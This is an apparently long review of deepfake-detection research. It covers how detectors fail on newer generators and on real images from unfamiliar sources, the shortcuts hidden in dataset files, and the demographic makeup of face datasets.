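Detectors do not necessarily fail on the output of a program missing from a dataset. DeepFaceLab is an offshoot of the autoencoder software used for the DeepFakes part of FaceForensics++. CapsuleForensics, a detector trained on an early version of that dataset, caught a larger share of the DeepFaceLab videos than of those made with the older software. Training on the same kind of generator seems to have mattered more here than training on the exact program.

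Pu and colleagues tested seven detectors and reported their F1 scores. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of "fake" verdicts that are right and recall R is the share of fakes caught. CapsuleForensics scored highest on the online videos, with 77%. That is modest, because half the test videos were fake, and a program that always answers "fake" would get 67%. But these scores don't show that the online fakes were harder to detect than the research ones, since six of the seven detectors scored higher on the online videos than on the six research datasets pooled together, and the seventh scored the same.

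The online videos differ from the research datasets in ways that a list of generators would not show. About 26% of the online videos had more than one face, while at least 92% of the videos in each research dataset had only one. In some online videos, most frames were unaltered. A detector that averages its scores over all frames can miss a few altered seconds in a long clip, and nearly a third of the online videos ran for more than 100 seconds.

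### Suspicious posts from 2024

Deepfake-Eval-2024 covers more kinds of fakes. Chandra and colleagues gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Most of these were uploaded for checking by users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists and fact-checkers, or flagged as possibly manipulated by users of the social network X. The material comes from 88 websites and includes 52 languages.

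Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources and looking for visible signs of AI, and dropped any they couldn't classify. The collection may therefore lack the most convincing fakes, which have no known original and no visible flaw.

Chandra and colleagues then compared each detector's AUC here with its AUC on the test data in its own paper. These are the results for video and images:

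| Detector | Medium | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| StyleFlow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues report an average drop of 50% for video and 45% for images. The image figure matches the table, but the three video detectors lost about 41% on average. After the drop, most of the detectors performed close to chance.

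The new generators may not be the only cause of the drop, because the real images and videos changed too. Every real item in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had struck somebody as suspicious, which probably makes the real class unusually hard to classify. Many items have also passed through social networks, and some have text across the picture.

The image detector UFD caught 99.9% of the fakes at its usual cut-off, but only because it labelled almost every image fake, so nearly all its mistakes were on real images. Another image detector, NPR, caught only 29% of the fakes. Missing generators could explain NPR's errors, but they don't explain why UFD labelled real images fake. Chandra and colleagues ran no test that would separate the causes of these two kinds of error.

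After further training on 60% of the collection, GenConViT's AUC on the rest rose to 0.82 and NPR's to 0.73, while UFD's stayed at 0.56. The best commercial detectors reached 0.79 for video and 0.90 for images, but they were tested on the full collection. The further training added new fakes and new real items together, so it is unclear from these gains which of them helped.

Before the extra training, GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from a diffusion model than on other videos. Afterwards the gap was 5.4%, which suggests that the earlier training data lacked examples from this type of generator.

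With more data, the gap shrank from 31% to 17% on videos that mix real and fake faces, but it grew from 17% to 35% on videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object or location. Most video detectors examine only the face, so they can't learn much from a fake in which the face is genuine, and adding more face generators to a dataset won't change that.

### Whole videos from seven recent generators

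DF26 uses the same real videos for every generator, which in-the-wild collections can't do. Shykula and colleagues chose 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking straight to the camera, in an official statement or in a studio interview. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote a description of each clip from four of its frames. Seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 made 2,420 fakes from these descriptions. The three open models also used the first frame of the real clip. All 2,691 videos, real and fake, are silent, five seconds long and the same resolution.

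The detector DFD-FCG's AUC fell from 0.943 on Celeb-DF++ to 0.498 on DF26, PwTF-DVD's from 0.923 to 0.631, and GenD-PE's from 0.899 to 0.697. The two datasets differ in their real videos as well as their generators, so the generators alone may not explain the drops. Comparisons between generators within DF26 are cleaner because each scenario uses the same real clips for every generator.

The next table gives AUCs for two detectors and the share of each generator's fakes that people recognised. "Text" and "image" show what the generator started from.

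| Generator | Released | GenD-PE | PwTF-DVD | Recognised by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, text | July 2025 | 0.586 | 0.929 | 52.1% |
| Wan 2.2, image | July 2025 | 0.661 | 0.877 | 33.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, text | November 2025 | 0.827 | 0.567 | 42.7% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, image | November 2025 | 0.648 | 0.419 | 46.0% |
| Wan 2.6, text | December 2025 | 0.883 | 0.716 | 75.2% |
| Veo 3.1, text | January 2026 | 0.766 | 0.267 | 47.5% |
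| Grok Imagine 1.0, text | January 2026 | 0.665 | 0.345 | 76.5% |
| Kling 3.0, text | February 2026 | 0.710 | 0.604 | 58.5% |
| LTX 2.3, text | March 2026 | 0.714 | 0.640 | 45.4% |
| LTX 2.3, image | March 2026 | 0.815 | 0.795 | 25.2% |

Newer generators were not consistently harder to detect. GenD-PE did worst on the oldest of the seven generators, and the image version of LTX 2.3, the most recent, was among the easiest for both detectors. PwTF-DVD's scores ranged from 0.929 on one Wan model to 0.267 on Google's Veo 3.1. As with DF40's StyleCLIP result, the low score means the detector picks up a difference between real and fake samples but tends to rate the real ones as more likely to be fake.

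In the human study, an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, took part in 232 sessions. They recognised 52.6% of DF26's fakes and mistook 24.0% of its real videos for fakes. They said "fake" more than twice as often for fakes as for real videos, so they did better than chance, although Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% near chance. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 64% of the time, which is still poor.

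People answered "fake" for 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 generated from a starting image, almost the same rate as for real clips. Both detectors in the table did fairly well on these clips, so they must be using traces that people don't notice.

To find out how much of the detectors' failure came from old training data, Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on the official statements, using fakes from one open generator at a time, and tested it on the other two scenarios. The version trained on FaceForensics++ averaged 0.760. Training on HunyuanVideo clips raised the average to 0.823, and the score rose from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo 3.1 and from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok. Training on Wan 2.2 raised the average only to 0.766, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.723.

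Shykula and colleagues conclude that old training data cause much of the failure. The HunyuanVideo result supports this, particularly because the training set had only 71 real clips and 71 fakes. The other two results suggest that training on a newer generator isn't enough by itself, and that the choice of generator matters a great deal. The retraining also replaced FaceForensics++'s real videos with DF26's, so the HunyuanVideo gain may come partly from the change in real videos.

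### Recent benchmarks with older generators

A new benchmark can still test detectors on fakes from older generators. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 337 participants. Its organisers took faces from CelebV-HQ, a collection of celebrity videos, and altered half of them. They made the training fakes with FaceSwap alone. The public test added StyleFeatureEditor, which edits facial attributes using StyleGAN, and FSGAN, a face swapper from 2019. A hidden test added one more method. None of the faces were wholly synthetic.

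The competition focused on detecting forgeries in degraded images. The organisers applied noise, blur and compression, and for the tests they also added less common distortions, such as a faint enlarged copy of the picture laid over itself. The winning team reached an AUC of 0.917 on the hidden test, and the next two teams reached 0.882 and 0.869. These scores show how well large modern networks can recognise older kinds of forgery in poor images, but they are weak evidence of how well such networks would detect output from newer generators such as Veo or Nano Banana.

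The choice of fakes also influenced how teams trained their detectors. The team that came fourth assembled 377,343 frames from 14 datasets, including FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF++ and DF40, and removed all the wholly synthetic faces. That was sensible for this test, but it would prepare a detector poorly for the fakes in DF26.

OmniFake tries to make the distance between training and test fakes explicit. Li, Xu and Chen (2026), in *VIGIL*, built it from about 105,000 real and 105,000 fake images. A detector trains on fakes from just three older programs, StyleGAN2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SimSwap, and then faces five levels:

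| Level | What the detector must handle |
|---|---|
| 1 | New people, same three generators |
| 2 | Other GANs and diffusion models, such as BigGAN and SDXL |
| 3 | Generators of other kinds, including Nano Banana, GPT-Image, Sora 2 and Veo 3 |
| 4 | Local changes to real pictures, such as filled-in regions and restored faces |
| 5 | Images from social media, with unknown generators |

OmniFake's levels give a researcher a better idea of where a detector starts to fail than one average would, but they don't form a consistent scale. Level 3 combines face swaps from FaceForensics++, made in 2019, with the output of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Level 5 takes both its real and its fake images from social media and other uncontrolled sources, so a drop in performance there has the same two possible causes as a drop on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Because OmniFake consists of images, it tests video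 generators only through still frames and leaves out any flaws in movement.

### Why older generators are still useful

Replacing the old datasets outright would remove the fixed test that makes it possible to compare detectors published years apart. If every new paper tested on fakes from the latest generators, nobody could tell whether a higher score meant a better detector or easier ones to detect.

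Datasets made to order also come with reliable labels. In FaceForensics++ the researcher knows which program made each fake, which real video it started from and which pixels changed. When the leader of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 labelling team rechecked a tenth of the data, the new labels differed for 6.6% of the videos and 9% of the images, mostly over whether an item should count as "unknown". The collection also doesn't record which program made each fake, so researchers can't use it to work out the weights in the formula above. Chandra and colleagues say that hand-labelled collections are too small for large-scale training and that datasets made to order are still needed.

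Older methods are also still in use. Deepfake-Eval-2024 includes face swaps and altered lip movements that people came across in 2024, alongside diffusion videos. Detectors that do well on newer fakes can still fail on older ones, as DF40's results for FaceSwap show.

Old fakes are not always easier for people to spot. Participants in the DF26 study also watched clips from Celeb-DF++, which includes the original Celeb-DF swaps from 2019. They recognised 47.6% of those swaps as fake, against 47.5% of the Veo 3.1 clips. The figure was 43.5% for InSwapper and 50.0% for SimSwap. Each of these figures rests on 38 to 118 answers, so small differences mean little. The reenactment programs were much easier to spot, at 94.2% for LivePortrait and 97.1% for HyperReenact. A good face swap leaves most of a real video untouched, which probably gives viewers less to notice than a fully generated scene.

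## How detectors learn the source of the real images

Most cross-dataset tests change both the real images and the generators at once. Some researchers separate the two effects by testing detectors on real images from a source not used in training and counting how many the detectors classify as fake.

### Where the real images come from

Dataset builders have five main sources of real images, and the choice of source fixes several properties of the real class at once.

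| Source | Examples | Cameras and era | Compression | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF | Any camera, often in a studio; 2019 or earlier | YouTube's, then the dataset's own | The uploader chose to publish |
| Open photo collections | OpenForensics, FFHQ | Flickr users' own cameras; mostly the 2010s or earlier | Flickr's, plus any later resizing | The photographer granted a licence |
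| News archives | DGM4 | Mostly professional cameras | Each outlet's own | The outlet chose to publish |
| Older research sets | GenImage (ImageNet), DF40's editing sets (CelebA) | Those of the older set: 2009 for ImageNet, 2015 for CelebA | The older set's, plus any later processing | Whatever the older set obtained |
| Paid participants | DFDC | Arranged by the builder; 2020 or earlier | Under the builder's control | The people filmed took part for pay |

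Only a builder who films people directly can easily ask them whether their faces may be swapped.

DFDC is the dataset of the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. According to *FairTalking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it features 3,426 paid actors and contains 23,654 real videos and 104,500 fakes made with eight methods. Hiring actors gives the dataset's builder control over recording and processing, but the videos may still be untypical because the actors know they are being filmed.

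Papers often list two versions of DFDC, a 2019 preview (usually called DFDCP) and the full 2020 dataset. Scores on the two are not interchangeable. In *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) used both to test detectors trained on FaceForensics++. EfficientNet-B4, an ordinary image-classification network, had an AUC of 0.641 on the preview and 0.709 on the full dataset. Forensics Adapter did worse on the full dataset, with an AUC of 0.843 compared with 0.890 on the preview.

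### Real videos that detectors call fake

Some detectors look for a pulse, because blood flow slightly changes the colour of the skin with each heartbeat and a generated face has no blood. Harraq tested simple detectors of this kind, which average the colour of the face in each frame and classify the resulting curve over 160 frames. He also tested a small classifier that uses CLIP's features.

All the detectors trained on real and fake videos from Celeb-DF++. Harraq set each detector's cut-off where false alarms and missed fakes were equally common, then ran the detectors on real videos from FaceForensics++. As a control, he used other YouTube videos collected the same way as Celeb-DF's real clips.

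| Detector | Fakes in training | Control videos called fake | Real FaceForensics++ videos called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face colour | Talking faces | 1% | 99.1% |
| Background colour | Talking faces | 3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP | Talking faces | 38% | 86.0% |
| Face colour | All 22 methods | 18% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | All 22 methods | 47% | 87.8% |

The face-colour detectors misclassified 99% of the real FaceForensics++ videos, and the other detectors misclassified a smaller share, though still most of them. The real videos in both datasets came from YouTube, but the detectors still treated them differently. What the builders did after downloading the videos may matter more than the platform. CLIP also classified many of the control videos as fake, which suggests that it had learned to accept an even narrower range of videos as real.

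The colour detectors relied on rapid flicker between consecutive frames, not on a pulse. On talking-face fakes, colour from a corner of the background worked as well as colour from the face, with an AUC of 0.998 for both. When Harraq added flicker at the level found in fakes to the colour curves of real videos, the detectors classified 99.8% of them as fake. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes had almost no effect. Real FaceForensics++ videos may flicker more because of how they were processed, but Harraq did not trace the cause of the detectors' errors on them.

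Classifiers trained only on real videos could tell the Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++ collections apart with an AUC of 1.000, using either colour curves or CLIP features. With shuffled labels the AUC was about 0.5, so the classifiers had not just memorised the videos. The tests used only about 100 real videos from Celeb-DF and 139 from FaceForensics++, but the results are too strong to be due to chance.

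### Clues in the video file

Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, found the same problem in four benchmarks of AI-generated video. A compressed video stores a few frames whole and the rest as changes from neighbouring frames, and a program can count the frames of each type without decoding any pictures. A simple classifier using only these counts separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.999 on GenVidBench, 0.997 on AIGVDBench, 0.893 on DVF and 0.839 on GenVideo.

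The real clips were longer than the generated ones and ran at different frame rates. Re-encoding every clip with the same settings and counting only a fixed number of frames brought the AUC on GenVidBench down to chance. The AUC stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on the other three datasets because the encoder still chose frame types according to the content. Forcing the same pattern of frame types on every clip and dropping clips shorter than two seconds removed the remaining clue.

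Most detectors take decoded frames, so they can't count frame types. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore also tested signals that survive decoding. They fitted a simple classifier to the features of several published detectors, and set the cut-off to flag 5% of the real clips in the training benchmark. Then they ran it on real clips from other collections. These are the shares called fake after training on AIGVDBench:

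| Features from | AIGVDBench | MSR-VTT | Kinetics-400 | DVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| WaveRep, final scores | 6% | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| WaveRep, internal features | 5% | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| ReStraV | 5% | 90% | 10% | 12% |

WaveRep looks for fine traces in the pixels, and ReStraV follows how a network's description of the scene changes over time. The worst results were on MSR-VTT, which GenVideo distributes at only 3 frames per second. At that rate, most of the 24 frames that ReStraV samples are repeats. The generated clips also tend to have low frame rates and small frames, so the experiment can't show whether a detector learned how the fakes were processed or the source of the real clips, because both would lead to the same mistakes.

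The cause is clearer for DVF, whose real clips use an older video format, MPEG-4 Part 2. After the team re-encoded them in the more common H.264, WaveRep flagged at most 6% of them based on its final scores.

A study of file size found a related clue in datasets that pair sound with video. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) scored each video by its size in megabytes, with larger files counting as more likely to be fake:

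| Dataset | AUC from file size | AUC from file size per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1M-Deepfakes | 0.701 | 0.912 |
| FakeAVCeleb | 0.663 | 0.858 |
| DFDC | 0.500 | – |

File size helped distinguish real videos from fakes in 1M-Deepfakes and FakeAVCeleb, even though the builders made the fakes from real videos in the same collection. Saving the altered videos again may have changed their file size, although Astrid and Foteinopoulou did not establish the cause. File size did not help on DFDC.

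A simple logistic regression based on size and duration also worked across datasets. It scored 0.849 when trained on 1M-Deepfakes and tested on FakeAVCeleb, and 0.865 in the other direction, so the two datasets share a shortcut. Astrid and Foteinopoulou have not yet tested whether this shortcut remains in the decoded pictures and sound, where an ordinary detector could use it.

### A test where changing the source made little difference

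FairTalking-Bench seems to contradict these results. Wu and colleagues took 2,964 real videos from DFDC, CelebV-HQ and HDTF, a collection of talking-head videos from YouTube. They made 23,712 fakes with eight programs that animate a portrait to match recorded speech. All the portraits came from FFHQ and the speech from TED talks.

To check whether detectors learn the source, they trained Xception on real videos from one collection plus fakes, and tested it on real videos from the other two:

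| Real videos in training | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DFDC | CelebV-HQ | 97.4% |
| DFDC | HDTF | 98.1% |
| CelebV-HQ | DFDC | 98.4% |
| CelebV-HQ | HDTF | 98.6% |
| HDTF | DFDC | 97.6% |
| HDTF | CelebV-HQ | 97.0% |

Whether the 97.0% accuracy is reassuring depends on the mix of real and fake videos in the test set, which Wu and colleagues don't state. If the test set held only real videos, the detector wrongly labelled 3% of them as fake. If it had the same mix as the whole dataset, with eight fakes for every real video, a program that always answered "fake" would score 88.9%. The detector could then score 97.0% while labelling as many as 27% of the real videos as fake.

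Even if the false-alarm rate was low, the design lets a detector succeed easily. Every fake, in training and in testing, starts from an FFHQ portrait, so a detector can learn what an animated FFHQ portrait looks like and treat everything else as real. The source of the real videos then makes no difference. In Harraq's experiment, many of the fakes came from the same footage as the real videos, so a detector was more likely to learn exactly what Celeb-DF's real videos looked like and classify anything different as fake.

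Another experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this reading. They used the same programs to make new fakes of the people in the real HDTF videos. Four detectors that had AUCs of at least 0.98 when the fakes showed FFHQ faces now had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.55. Their AUCs also fell, to between 0.38 and 0.50, on videos that the team recorded of 126 participants.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the detectors had probably used identity as a shortcut. But the new fakes were also made from a video frame instead of a sharp Flickr photograph, so the detectors may have been recognising the type of picture. Fakes made from frames of other HDTF speakers would help to separate these explanations, because they would show different people in the same type of picture.

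The studies also differ in that Wu and colleagues tested only Xception in this way, while Harraq used colour curves and CLIP. The three real collections used by Wu's team may also be more alike than Celeb-DF and FaceForensics++ are. The team found that the frequency content of the three was almost identical, with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, although photographs of faces probably score highly on this measure in general.

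### How a separate AUC for each dataset hides the problem

A detector can treat a whole collection as more suspicious than another and still have a perfect AUC on both. Suppose it gives these scores:

| | Real videos | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Set B | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Within each set, every fake scores higher than every real video, so both AUCs are 1.0. Pooling two sets of the same size lowers the AUC to 0.75, because a quarter of the fake-real pairs consist of a fake from A (0.3) and a real video from B (0.5), and the detector ranks these the wrong way round. No cut-off gives an accuracy above 75% on the pooled set. A cut-off of 0.2 flags every real video in B as fake, and a cut-off of 0.6 misses every fake in A.

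In general, the pooled AUC is

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ AUC(Rᵢ, Fⱼ),

where Rᵢ is the real videos of set i, Fⱼ is the fakes of set j, and pᵢ and qⱼ are the shares of all real videos and all fakes that come from those sets. The usual cross-dataset tables show only the terms where i and j are the same. The formula also shows a weakness of pooling, which is that the result depends on the mix. If 90% of the real videos came from B and 90% of the fakes from A, the pooled AUC would be 0.19. With the proportions reversed, it would be 0.99.

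Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World*, measured the effect on real data. They trained detectors on four datasets together and then tested them on images from all four, without telling the detector which dataset an image came from. The pooled AUC of ten existing detectors ranged from 0.685 to 0.895, and their mean accuracy from 65% to 78%. Effort had the best scores on both measures, and these are its results at the usual cut-off:

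| Dataset | Fakes caught | Real images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 92.4% | 73.1% |
| Celeb-DF | 98.5% | 52.1% |
| DFDC preview | 84.2% | 73.1% |
| WildDeepfake | 65.5% | 88.2% |

Although Effort was trained on both Celeb-DF and WildDeepfake, it flags nearly half the real images in Celeb-DF as fake and misses a third of the fakes in WildDeepfake. It would need a higher cut-off on Celeb-DF and a lower one on WildDeepfake. The main comparison gives a pooled AUC but none for each dataset, so it isn't clear how much of the error comes from scores shifting between datasets and how much from weak detection within each one.

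Luo and colleagues compared the real images of one dataset with the fakes of another, which gives the terms of the formula that the usual tables leave out. They used five test sets, which makes 20 such pairs:

| Detector | Average AUC within datasets | Average AUC across datasets | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.665 |
| SFAM (their own) | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.747 |
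| Effort | 0.853 | 0.850 | 0.731 |
| UCF | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.681 |
| Xception | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.623 |
| CLIP | 0.739 | 0.740 | 0.601 |

The reported drops are substantial, but the average scores barely change. When a detector scores a whole dataset too high, it does better than usual on that dataset's fakes and worse on its real images, so much of the error cancels out in the average. The score on the worst pair is more informative. Forensics Adapter scored 0.980 with real images from one of the first Celeb-DF and the DFDC preview and fakes from the other, but 0.665 when the two sources were swapped.

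The five test sets are not fully independent because they include two versions of Celeb-DF and both versions of DFDC. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) holds out whole families of related datasets so that related versions don't end up in both training and testing. Its best single detector had an AUC of 0.930 with each family weighted equally and 0.908 with each video weighted equally.

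### Are the "real" photographs too old?

Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that researchers have worked hard to collect varied fakes but keep reusing the same old photographs as the real class. Of the 15 image collections they surveyed, eight used ImageNet, from 2009, and seven used LSUN, from 2015. LAION-5B is a much newer and larger collection of web images, but the iPhone pictures in it were seven to eight years old on average, and hardly any dated from after 2021.

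People now take more than 90% of photographs with phones, whose built-in processing is missing from most of these collections. Some of this processing uses neural networks related to those that generate fakes, so Keuper and Keuper expect detectors to raise false alarms on phone pictures. They conclude that the field needs a new definition of "real" and ask whether detecting "fake" images is a sound goal.

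They tested several detectors of generated images on 1,000 iPhone pictures from LAION-5B and on a few dozen raw files that they took with an iPhone 13 mini and a 15 Pro. These are the shares accepted as real:

| Detector | Usual benchmark photographs | iPhone pictures from LAION-5B | Raw iPhone files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Fusing | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| GRAM | 67% | 92% | 87% |
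| DCT | 75% | 88% | 50% |
| LGrad | 74% | 74% | 27% |

Three of the five detectors did much worse on the raw files than on the usual photographs, CNNSpot did equally well on both, and GRAM did better on the raw files. A sixth detector, DIRE, rejected every iPhone picture of either kind.

The raw-file result is weak evidence for the argument about phone processing, because there were few raw files and they differed from the other pictures in size and compression as well. Raw files also normally skip part of the processing that phones apply to ordinary pictures. A comparison of the same scenes in good and poor light, taken with the same phone, is closer to a proper test. The DCT detector accepted all the well-lit pictures but only half of the dark ones. Phones enhance dark pictures more, which could explain the difference, but dark pictures also have more noise. The later tests by von Stryk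 and Keuper are better evidence that false alarms on phone pictures are common.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Real Distribution Bias Correction*, start from nearly the opposite premise. They write that although cameras change, every real picture records a physical scene under the same laws of light, so real images as a whole are much more stable than fakes. On this view, the real images in existing datasets are biased samples from one fixed population.

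The disagreement is partly about which properties of a picture matter. Shadows and reflections follow the same physical laws on any camera, but many detectors rely on fine patterns of noise and sharpness, which depend on the camera's software. Keuper and Keuper have the stronger case about those patterns.

### Which remedies work

**Processing all the videos alike** greatly helps some detectors. Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every clip with the same format, frame rate and frame size, then retrained and retested the detectors. Based on final scores, WaveRep then flagged at most 9% of the real clips in any collection, and CLIP at most 13%. But ReStraV still flagged 43% of MSR-VTT, whose low original frame rate leaves repeated frames after re-encoding.

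After the re-encoding, ReStraV's score on GenVidBench also fell from 0.852 to 0.601, almost the same as the 0.587 its features reach when separating two collections of real clips. In the original files, only the generated clips had a frame rate low enough to give ReStraV repeated frames, but afterwards every clip did. A shared re-encoding can also erase traces of generation, so a lower score does not prove that the earlier one was false.

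A builder can also match the classes by making training fakes out of real pictures. Luo and colleagues pasted parts of fake faces into real ones and made blended pictures as SBI does. Adding these fakes to a CLIP detector's training raised its average AUC within datasets from 0.739 to 0.858 and its AUC on the worst pair from 0.601 to 0.725. The detector became better at finding forgeries in general, so the gain does not show that it relied less on the source.

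**Training on several real sources** has limited effect. The detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested had trained on four real sources and still needed a different cut-off for each. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained a classifier on the motion data stored in GenVidBench's files, using both of the benchmark's real collections, and tested it on AIGVDBench. The AUC was 0.488, compared with 0.480 and 0.496 when they used only one collection. Both collections came from YouTube, so the second may have added little variety.

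Cheng and colleagues had more success with a network that adds a faint pattern to each image to bring out traces of forgery, and then trained the detector further. This raised Effort's pooled AUC from 0.895 to 0.933 and its mean accuracy from 78% to 88%. On three collections outside the training data, accuracy changed by about one percentage point in either direction, so the method helped with the sources it had trained on but not with new ones.

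Several labelled real sources are still useful for testing, because they let a researcher measure how well a detector's features tell one real collection from another. Of the four video benchmarks, only GenVidBench supplied them. Scoring much higher at telling real from fake than at telling real collections apart doesn't guarantee that features will do as well on another benchmark. Six sets of features had a gap of at least 0.15 on GenVidBench, but only WaveRep's two kept their scores after retraining on AIGVDBench.

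Taking real and fake images from the same source removes many differences in processing. Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues built the WildRF dataset from pictures on Reddit, X and Facebook for *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024). Detectors trained on a standard set of GAN images and ImageNet-style photographs averaged between 50.5% and 68.3% accuracy on WildRF. The team's own detector reached an average precision of 93.7% after training on pictures from social media.

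In one dataset, the real pictures came from posts with hashtags such as #nofilter and #streetphotography, and the fakes from posts with tags such as #AIart and #midjourney. People probably post different subjects under those tags, so a detector could learn to tell street scenes from fantasy art instead of real pictures from fakes. The labels also depend on users tagging their pictures honestly.

Liu and colleagues correct the distribution of real images that the detector learns from. They repeatedly draw batches of real training images and compute each batch's mean and covariance, which describes how the values vary together. By the central limit theorem, these statistics follow a normal distribution when the batches are large and the images are independent draws from one population. They estimate that distribution, sample from it during training, and use the samples to rescale the network's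 features. This exposes the detector to more variation in real images than the dataset contains. They report better results than earlier detectors both within and across datasets.

The central limit theorem can't correct for bias in the training data, because it describes how batch averages vary around the mean of the population the images came from, which here is one biased dataset. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't recover the true distribution this way, and claim only to extend the range around the training data. The theorem applies equally well to batches of fakes, so the separation of real from fake has to come from their further assumption that the statistics of individual real images are closer to a normal distribution than those of fakes.

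**Resetting the cut-off** does not change the detector itself. Cakiroglu and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each target collection, using half of its real clips. On the other half, the average false-alarm rate returned to 4–7%. The share of generated clips caught fell slightly for good detectors and sharply for weak ones. It fell from 95% to 93% for WaveRep, using its final scores, and from 39% to 22% for ReStraV.

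To set the cut-off, the method needs clips from the target source that are known to be real, and the team had at least 231 for each source. A video platform could collect these from its own users, but a journalist who receives a single video from a stranger has none.

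## Whose faces the datasets contain

The source of the real images also determines whose faces a detector learns to accept as real. Datasets built from YouTube searches, such as FaceForensics++, contain people who present to a camera. Others contain celebrities, people whom news editors chose to cover, or whoever the users of a photo-sharing site photographed. Only dataset builders who hire actors can decide in advance how many people from each demographic group to include.

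| Dataset | Women | Ethnicity or skin tone | Age | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 58.3% | 61.7% white; under 5% African or Indian | – | Three outside annotators |
| Celeb-DF | 43.2% | 88.1% white, 6.8% African American, 5.1% Asian | 6.4% under 30; 39% aged 50 or over | The dataset's builders |
| DFDC preview | 74% | 68% white, 20% African American, 9% East Asian, 3% South Asian | – | The builders' rough estimate |
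| DFDC | 54% | – | – | The builders |
| AI-Face | About half | 66% in two middle skin tones; 1% in the three lightest | 50% aged 25–44 | Software |
| FairTalking-Bench | 50% | 25% each Asian, Black, Indian and white | Six equal bands | Software, then people |

The FaceForensics++ figures come from Trinh and Liu's *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021), and the DFDC figures come from Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site*. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) describes a dataset with only 66 actors.

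Asian people appear in 5.1% of Celeb-DF's real videos, which is 30 of 590 and covers about three people. If the test set has the same mix, about nine of its 178 real videos show them. Misclassifying one of those nine would change the group's false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points, so Celeb-DF has too few of these videos to test whether a detector treats Asian people fairly. The same is true of Celeb-DF++ and the Celeb-DF half of DF40, which reuse those videos.

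Making the fakes can worsen the shortage. The DFDC preview's builders swapped faces between people of similar appearance, comparing skin tone, facial hair and glasses. Rowan and Pears (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Temporal Dependency in Deepfake Video Detection*, count the swaps that such a rule allows within one group as

y = k²n(n − 1),

where n is the number of people in the group and k the number of videos of each. The preview's shares correspond to about 45 white, 13 African American, six East Asian and two South Asian actors. With equal numbers of videos per person and swaps only within groups, white actors would supply 68% of the people but 91% of the possible swaps. The two South Asian actors would supply 0.1%.

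### Guessed labels and self-reported ones

Most of these labels record how a person looks to another person or to a program. Trinh and Liu showed three graduate students five frames of each person in FaceForensics++ and labeled gender and race by majority vote. The students agreed with one another 76% of the time.

FairFace, a program that many fairness studies use, classifies gender more accurately than race. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested it on 739 labelled portraits. Its accuracy was 97.0% for gender and 86.6% for race, using five racial categories. On generated faces, its accuracy for race fell to 78.9%.

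Random labelling errors make unequal treatment of groups look smaller. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20% of real people in one group and 10% in another of the same size, and the labelling software puts 13% of each group in the other. The measured rates would be 18.7% and 11.3%, a gap of 7.4 points instead of 10.

In *AI-Face* (2024), Lin, Santosh and colleagues merged existing collections into 400,885 real and 1,245,660 fake faces and labelled them with their own software. For gender and age, they trained a classifier on photographs of people with public profiles. They compared its labels with those in *Analyzing Fairness in Deepfake Detection With Massively Annotated Databases* (2022), which had added labels to several older datasets. On a random sample from DFD, Google's collection of deepfakes of hired actors, the 2022 gender labels matched the majority view of three people 70.9% of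 the time, and the *AI-Face* labels matched it 92.3% of the time. Conclusions about gender that rest on the 2022 DFD labels therefore need rechecking.

Skin tone is harder to measure. Lin and colleagues' program finds the dominant colour of the skin pixels and picks the nearest of ten reference shades. Strong light or overexposure also makes skin look pale, so the result depends on lighting and exposure as much as on the person's skin tone.

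Self-reported labels avoid these problems but are rare. Casual Conversations v2, which contains only real faces, records the gender participants reported. Lin and colleagues used it to test 12 detectors trained on AI-Face. The detectors classified between 7% and 32% of the faces as fake, and the gap between men and women ranged from 0.6 to 7.6 percentage points.

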